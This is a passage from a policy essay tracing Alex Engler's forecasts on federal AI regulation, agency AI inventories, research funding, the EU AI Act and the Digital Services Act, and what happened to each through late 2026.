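The principles are voluntary, and some campaigners called them "toothless". Engler thought this criticism missed the point. In *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections*, published by Lawfare that October, he wrote that the document "was never going to have teeth", because only the agencies could enforce anything. He was right about the science office's powers, but Eric Lander, its director in 2021, had promised that the document would have teeth. Lander resigned in February 2022, before the document was finished.

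Engler judged that the agencies had made real but "uneven" progress. He credited their work on commercial surveillance, hiring, credit, health care, educational technology and property valuation. He saw the housing department's work on valuation as a model of how to regulate. A group of agencies led by the department had started from a social problem, the undervaluing of homes owned by Black and Latino families, and found that automated valuation models were one cause. These models make larger errors in mainly Black neighbourhoods, and the group called for rules on them as part of a wider plan.

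Engler was much more critical of the gaps. The Education Department had nothing addressing the algorithms that help determine what many students pay for college. The Labor Department's only project on surveillance concerned workers trying to form a union. Law enforcement troubled him most, because the Blueprint opens with a disclaimer that weakens even its voluntary principles for the police, and no law enforcement official spoke at the launch.

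In the Lawfare article, Engler also took a different view of Europe than he had in February. He now defended the American method of regulating one sector at a time, because agencies could hire experts and learn as they went. He argued that the AI Act tried to set fairly uniform rules for everything from elevators to mortgage approval, and would suddenly give many regulators an enormous task. He still wanted both governments to protect people from AI, but he no longer described their methods as converging.

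His complaints about the White House relate to the third item on his 2021 list, his expectation that the National AI Initiative Office might lead on AI and help agencies share what they knew. In October 2022 he wrote that the White House had yet to coordinate AI regulation effectively, and asked it to do the kind of work he had imagined for the office. AI research had a task force and AI commerce had an advisory committee, launched that April, but regulation had no similar body. Congress was also most generous toward research. In late July it passed the CHIPS and Science Act, a successor to the Senate's 2021 competition bill. The act covered about $280 billion for computer chips and science, though Congress still had to provide much of the research money separately.

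### The Stanford study of the 2020 instructions

Engler blamed the Biden administration for neglecting two instructions inherited from Trump, the OMB regulation memo and the Trustworthy AI Order. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) provide the best evidence for this charge in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*. Their study first appeared as a white paper on 20 December 2022, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI policy and research institute.

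The researchers identified every action required by the Trustworthy AI Order, a 2020 law on AI in government, and the 2019 order behind the OMB regulation memo. In October and November 2022, they searched public documents to see which actions the government had carried out. They gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where a requirement was vague, and counted an action as done even if it was late.

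The government had carried out 12 of the 45 requirements and failed to carry out 7. The researchers could not determine the status of the other 26. (The paper's main text gives 11 as carried out, but its appendix tables add up to 12, which matches the paper's reported 27%.) Three of the seven unmet requirements were for documents on which Engler's 2021 predictions depended: the agency AI plans, the published inventories and OMB's roadmap.

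The researchers looked for AI plans from 41 agencies at the web address OMB had prescribed, on Google, on each agency's own search page and on the government's AI website. They found five, so 36 agencies had published no plan eighteen months after the deadline. The Departments of Transportation and Commerce were among the 36, although they oversee aviation, road safety and technical standards.

Most of the five plans contained little. The Department of Energy had written "None" in every section. The aid agency USAID named no legal powers and no planned rules. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Veterans Affairs also reported no powers over AI, though both listed uses of AI that interested them. Only the Department of Health and Human Services had done what Engler hoped for in January 2021. It identified:

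- 11 laws that let it regulate AI, directly or indirectly;
- 32 collections of information about AI;
- 12 priority uses, such as software that detects wrist fractures;
- 10 barriers, including isolated data and privacy rules;
- 4 planned regulatory actions.

Engler, who counted 12 laws, considered this the only meaningful response. He did not believe the agencies that said they had no powers. The Lawfare article points out that the Environmental Protection Agency had regulated air quality models since 1978, and that the Energy Department sets efficiency rules for appliances and buildings that increasingly contain AI. The health department's plan supports his argument that the exercise was worth doing, because it shows how much an agency could find when it looked.

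The inventories are harder to count, because an agency without one might not use AI. Lawrence and colleagues therefore repeated the count for large agencies (those with more than 400 employees) and for agencies that *Government by Algorithm* had already identified as using or considering AI. They also counted each group both with sub-agencies separate and with sub-agencies included in their parent department.

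| Agencies counted | Total | Without an inventory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, sub-agencies separate | 220 | 168 | 76% |
| All, parent level | 78 | 61 | 78% |
| Large, sub-agencies separate | 125 | 78 | 62% |
| Large, parent level | 37 | 21 | 57% |
| Large with known AI, sub-agencies separate | 49 | 23 | 47% |
| Large with known AI, parent level | 23 | 11 | 48% |

The 76% figure probably overstates the failure, since it includes many tiny bodies that may have had nothing to report. The 48% figure is fairer, but it still means that almost half of the large departments and agencies with known AI projects had published no valid inventory. One of those 11 was the housing department, which declared that it had no relevant uses even though the earlier report had found some.

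According to the study, the council of chief information officers issued its guidance in the autumn of 2021 and told agencies to submit their inventories by 22 March 2022. The researchers also treat this as the publication deadline, which is slightly harsh because the Trustworthy AI Order allowed another 120 days, until 20 July. But they began their search three months after even the July deadline.

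Engler correctly predicted that the inventories would be the most extensive catalogue of federal AI so far. The Departments of Commerce, Energy and the Interior alone listed 159 uses, two more than *Government by Algorithm* had found across the whole government. The comparison is slightly biased toward the inventories, because the order's definition of AI is broader than the machine learning that the earlier report covered.

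The inventories were also missing important systems. The border agency left out the facial recognition system it uses to check travellers, although it had published a website about the system. The tax agency's system for detecting refund fraud, apparently the one whose use of prison data had worried Engler, was missing because neither the agency nor the Treasury had published an inventory. Agencies that did publish had to give only the department, the name of the system and a description. As Engler complained in October, readers could not learn where the data came from or whether a contractor had built the system. Readers therefore could not use the inventories to answer his question of whether existing systems broke the order's principles.

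OMB had published no roadmap that met the order's terms. A 2021 federal data plan contained four AI milestones, but Lawrence and colleagues did not count it because it did not mention the policy guidance that the roadmap was supposed to schedule.

The study's main limitation is that the researchers saw only public documents. Agencies may have sent plans to OMB privately, so no conclusion can be drawn from the 26 requirements whose status is unknown. This matters less for the plans, inventories and roadmap, because the government was supposed to publish all three. The researchers also had to estimate which agencies the instructions covered. They asked a member of the responsible White House committee for the list but received no answer.

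The white paper blames a shortage of staff, expertise and leadership, made worse by vague instructions, but accepts that agencies may also have cared less about orders from a departing president. Engler made allowance for understaffed agencies and the pandemic. Lack of capacity is probably not the only reason, since several agencies published an inventory or an explanation within months of the white paper, which suggests that they could have done so earlier if pressed. By then Congress had increased the pressure by writing the inventories into law in the defence act for 2023, passed in December 2022, so a president could no longer abolish them by revoking Trump's order.

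## What became of the six developments from 2023 to December 2026

Engler had thought that American and European rules were starting to align, but in an April 2023 Brookings paper he concluded that they were heading for "significant misalignment" in many uses of AI. He was most concerned about online platforms and decisions that shape people's lives, such as who gets a job, a loan or a university place.

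The EU and the United States still agreed on principles but differed in legal powers. Engler found near-perfect overlap between the qualities an AI system should have under the AI Act, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the American risk framework. The AI Act would let regulators investigate and fine companies across a whole list of uses, while an American agency had to stretch an older law to cover AI, perhaps through untested lawsuits. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, might use financial advisers' duty to their clients to make an investment algorithm serve the investor's interests. That could be a useful protection, but it would not match the EU's requirements for the same software.

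Shared technical standards could have narrowed the gap, but Engler doubted they would. The EU needed many standards quickly and might settle them before American regulators had time to take part. Several of those regulators, including those for hiring and credit, may never have worked closely with standards bodies.

The United States had nothing comparable to the DSA for platforms. Engler compared policies for eight kinds of AI and listed no American policy for four of them: chatbots, social media algorithms, e-commerce algorithms and generative AI. He also saw a problem with companies building on each other's models. A European firm might adapt an American language model to assess job applicants' cover letters. The firm would then be responsible for a high-risk AI system and would have to show that the system was robust and explainable, even though it could access the underlying model only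 over the internet.

He was more hopeful about physical products, because many American manufacturers already meet EU safety rules to sell there. He also thought conflicting rules on hiring or credit software would do less immediate harm than they otherwise would, since companies already adapt much of that software to each country.

The paper reverses the February 2022 article mainly because Engler now looked at what agencies could enforce instead of what they had started. He kept one part of the earlier argument, that some American agencies were ahead of their European counterparts, but expected the Europeans to catch up once the AI Act gave them new powers and funding. His second reading was better, but he underestimated how easily a new president could undo the American work.

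### Federal rules for private AI

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, most of what the agencies had produced on AI was guidance, which an agency can withdraw much more easily than a regulation. Much of that guidance was based on disparate impact, the legal theory that an unjustified discriminatory effect can be illegal even if nobody intended it. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to stop relying on that theory as far as the law allowed.

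The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had already taken down the web pages of its AI initiative. They were still missing in March 2026, according to the National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026). The law firm Seyfarth's annual survey, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), reports that the commission also removed its 2022 guidance on hiring software and disability and a 2023 document on testing such software for unequal effects. The commission cut many of the statisticians and economists it needs to prove unintentional discrimination. In September 2025 it told field offices to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact.

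The underlying law did not change. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still prohibits hiring practices with an unjustified discriminatory effect, and applicants can sue without the commission's help. Derek Mobley, who applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software, is suing Workday rather than the employers. In May 2025 a federal court in California provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over across the country to join the age discrimination claims. The group could be very large, since Workday disclosed that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software. The case may do more than the guidance did to settle who is responsible for hiring algorithms.

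The government has reversed its position on housing twice since Engler wrote. HUD (2026) proposed on 14 January to remove its rule on discriminatory effects, less than three years after restoring it. It had told staff the previous September to give priority to intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. People can still sue over discriminatory effects because the Supreme Court accepted such claims in 2015, a decision that Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026) recounts. Without the rule, however, judges would have to rely on past cases to work out the burden of proof, which is the issue Engler had wanted HUD to act on.

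The most complete reversal was in credit. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew 67 guidance documents, including its 2022 statement on explaining credit refusals made by algorithms, according to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault. In the withdrawal notice, the CFPB (2025) argued that agencies should not use guidance to impose obligations. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) adds that the withdrawal was not necessarily final. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation still require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but the bureau has stopped explaining how that duty applies to algorithms.

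The CFPB then changed the regulation itself. Its rule of 22 April 2026, in effect since 21 July, states that the credit act does not cover disparate impact. The bureau had already stopped using the theory in its inspections and enforcement, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports. A lender whose model rejects far more applicants from one group now faces little risk of action by the bureau unless there is evidence that it intended to discriminate. The National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups have sued, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading.

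Fourteen state attorneys general responded in September 2026 with their own guidance. They affirmed that civil rights protections in housing, lending and employment remain enforceable and promised to keep enforcing them, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has kept its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. In December 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after the company's system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Under Trump it has continued to pursue companies that deceive customers about AI, but in December 2025 it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews, saying the order burdened innovation. The FTC never issued the commercial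 surveillance rules it began considering in 2022.

Measures on physical products lasted better. In December 2024, the Food and Drug Administration finished its guidance on medical software that changes after approval. The road safety agency loosened its crash-reporting order in 2025 but still requires reports. Both agencies check specific products for safety, and their work on AI did not depend on disparate impact.

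Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law by June 2026 (Felt and Pan, *Governance of AI*, Atlantic Council brief, 2026). It has passed narrower measures, such as a 2025 law that requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Trump's allies tried to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate rejected a moratorium 99 to 1 in July 2025. That December, Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state laws the administration considers harmful to innovation.

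States passed their own laws anyway. California has required developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

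### The government's own use of AI

OMB eventually gave agencies the detailed instructions that Engler had hoped its 2021 roadmap would schedule. In October 2023 Biden signed a broad executive order on AI, and in March 2024 OMB issued memo M-24-10. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a plan for complying with the memo. Agencies also had to test and monitor any AI system that could affect people's rights or safety, and assess its impact. An agency that didn't do this had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver.

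Agencies complied much better than they had with the earlier instructions. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 19 of the 24 major agencies posted their plans on time and the other five did so within weeks. Of the major and large independent agencies combined, 86% published either a plan or a statement that they did not use AI. Only 12% of the agencies concerned had published the earlier AI plans, on which Engler's first prediction depended.

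The two percentages measure different tasks. The earlier plans covered an agency's powers over private companies, while the later ones covered its own use of AI, which is easier to write about. Many of the new plans lacked detail. Of the 42 agencies whose plans the researchers examined, 25 were writing internal guidance on generative AI, but only 14 specified safeguards and oversight, and 9 explained how these would work.

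Agencies were also short of money and staff. Nearly nine in ten chief AI officers had another job, and 65% of agencies had not specifically asked Congress for AI funding. According to FedScoop's *Stanford report*, the researchers drew on interviews with officials to warn of "compliance theater", in which agencies under tight deadlines might follow the rules on paper without managing AI any better.

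The Trump administration has since rescinded both the Biden order and the OMB memo (Stanford HAI, *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*). But the replacement, memo M-25-21 of April 2025, kept much of the structure. Agencies still need chief AI officers, compliance plans and inventories. A single category of "high-impact" AI replaced the two categories for rights and safety, and agencies had a year to apply minimum safeguards to it. The rules for federal agencies survived the change of president far better than those for private companies.

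In *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape*, Alondra Nelson, who led work on the Blueprint at the White House, sees some common ground with Europe. She points out that the high-impact category includes scoring individuals for risk and identifying people by their faces in public places, which the AI Act restricts heavily. The resemblance is limited because the American memo binds only federal agencies and generally allows such systems if the agency follows the safeguards.

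By April 2026, agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI in 41 submissions, including 445 high-impact uses, according to Felt and Pan. The total is about twice the just over 1,700 uses that OMB first reported for 2024. It is a rough measure of how much AI the government uses, because an agency might list a chatbot for its entire staff as one use but list several small models separately.

In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office reported that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but that 15 of these 20 early lists had incomplete or inaccurate data. In July 2025 it reported that the uses listed by the 11 agencies it examined had nearly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110, and that their uses of generative AI had grown from 32 to 282.

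The inventories have become more informative as well as longer. From 2024, OMB asked agencies whether a contractor had built each system. For riskier systems, it also asked what data they used and whether anyone had assessed their impact. Engler had complained in 2022 that readers could learn none of this. Readers can now begin to check individual systems against the government's principles if the agency has answered fully.

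OMB's newer memo, M-26-04 of December 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that meet the administration's "unbiased AI principles". Felt and Pan still describe implementation across agencies as uneven and note that no statute sets consistent standards for federal AI.

### The National AI Initiative Office

The law that created the National AI Initiative Office is still in force, but the office plays no visible part in the main decisions on AI. Its director, Lynne Parker, left in August 2022. Biden's 2023 order gave coordination to a new White House AI Council, chaired by the president's deputy chief of staff for policy. This placed coordination higher in the hierarchy than Engler had imagined.

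In January 2025 Trump ordered his science adviser, his national security adviser and a new special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency to write a national AI plan. Neither that order nor his December 2025 order on state laws assigned anything to the office. In October 2026 he announced another body, an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as the *Washington Examiner* reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

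Engler had also thought the office could help agencies share what they knew. The council of chief AI officers, which OMB runs, now has that role. One official told the Stanford researchers that there was "too little actual knowledge about AI" within the council, according to FedScoop.

### Research money and computers

The network of research institutes kept growing. The National Science Foundation (NSF) added seven in May 2023 and two for astronomy in 2024. In July 2025 it announced $100 million for five more awards and a hub to connect the network. Three of those awards renewed institutes from 2020, so the number of institutes rose by only two, to 29. The programme has continued through two changes of government since Engler described it in January 2021, and has more than four times the seven institutes it had then.

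Shared computing for researchers has made slower progress. In 2023 the Biden administration intended to seek $2.6 billion over six years for the National AI Research Resource, the research cloud that Parker's task force had planned. Congress did not provide the money. NSF instead began a pilot in January 2024 with other agencies and companies that contributed computing time, models and funding. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 supported the project, and NSF then invited bids to run a permanent operations centre.

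The Department of Energy's role also grew in November 2025, when Trump ordered it to build a platform for AI research, the Genesis Mission, on the national laboratories' supercomputers and data. Engler had expected researchers to use the department's machines for this kind of work.

For 2026, the White House proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half, to $3.9 billion, while largely sparing AI. The cut would still have hurt AI researchers considerably, because they also draw on mathematics, computer science and training programmes that NSF does not count as AI. Congress rejected the cut and in January 2026 gave the agency $8.75 billion, slightly less than the year before.

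### The AI Act

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the Commission proposed it. The Act kept the structure Engler had predicted, with most duties applying to high-risk AI systems, but added separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers of these models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

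The duties were always going to start in stages. The bans, including the one on social scoring, have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The main high-risk duties should have followed in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them:

| High-risk AI systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
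| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to a *National Law Review* article of that month, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The European standards bodies were late with their standards, so companies had no settled way to show that they complied. In 2023, Engler had expected the number and novelty of the standards to be a very significant challenge.

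The postponement also supports his February 2022 warning that significant oversight might be years away. Companies that screen job applicants with AI will not have to meet the Act's high-risk duties until more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. Until then, the GDPR remains applicants' main protection against automated decisions in Europe.

Another of Engler's early questions, who is responsible when AI causes harm, has only a partial answer. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in September 2022 but dropped it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A revised EU law on defective products covers software, and member states had until December 2026 to adopt it. It helps people injured by a faulty product but offers little to someone unfairly refused a job by an algorithm.

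Engler's concern about trade has become more pressing. Nelson describes an American administration openly hostile to European regulation and willing to defend its technology companies against it. Engler had hoped the United States and the EU would cooperate through the Trade and Technology Council, but it last met in April 2024, under Biden.

### The Digital Services Act

The DSA's strictest duties took effect in late August 2023 for the first 19 very large platforms and search engines, including Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Amazon's shop. Outsiders can now see much more of how these companies work. Platforms must send the reasons for their moderation decisions to a public database, and the largest ones have opened searchable archives of their advertisements. They published the first independent audits in November 2024.

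Engler had placed most hope in researchers' access to data. The DSA provides two kinds. Researchers who meet certain conditions can ask for data that is already public on a platform, such as posts and view counts. For internal data, which could show how a recommender system affects what people see, the procedure is longer:

1. The researcher applies to the national regulator, with a description of the project and of how the data will stay secure.
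2. The regulator checks that the researcher is independent of commercial interests and that the project concerns risks the DSA covers.
3. The regulator sends the platform a formal request for the data.
4. The platform must provide it or propose an alternative, for instance if disclosure would expose trade secrets.

This second route opened only on 29 October 2025, because the Commission first had to write the detailed rules. That left researchers little time to apply, receive data and finish studies by the end of 2026, so it is too early to tell whether internal data will be as valuable as Engler hoped.

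The first route has existed since 2023, but platforms have often made it difficult to use. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers had used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and offered a more restricted replacement. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were breaking the DSA by putting researchers through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data.

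The Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million on 5 December 2025, its first fine under the DSA. It found that X misled users with its paid "verified" badges, ran an inadequate advertisement database and obstructed researchers' access to public data. Engler had described the duties on advertisement databases and researcher access in January 2021. TikTok avoided a fine over its own advertisement database by making binding promises to improve it.

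The fine was well below the maximum of 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, but it provoked a strong reaction in Washington. Later that month the American government imposed entry bans on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the DSA's introduction, and on four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. Engler had recommended in 2023 that the EU let American researchers take part in studies of platform data. The DSA does not prevent this, but the American government now offers little support for such cooperation.
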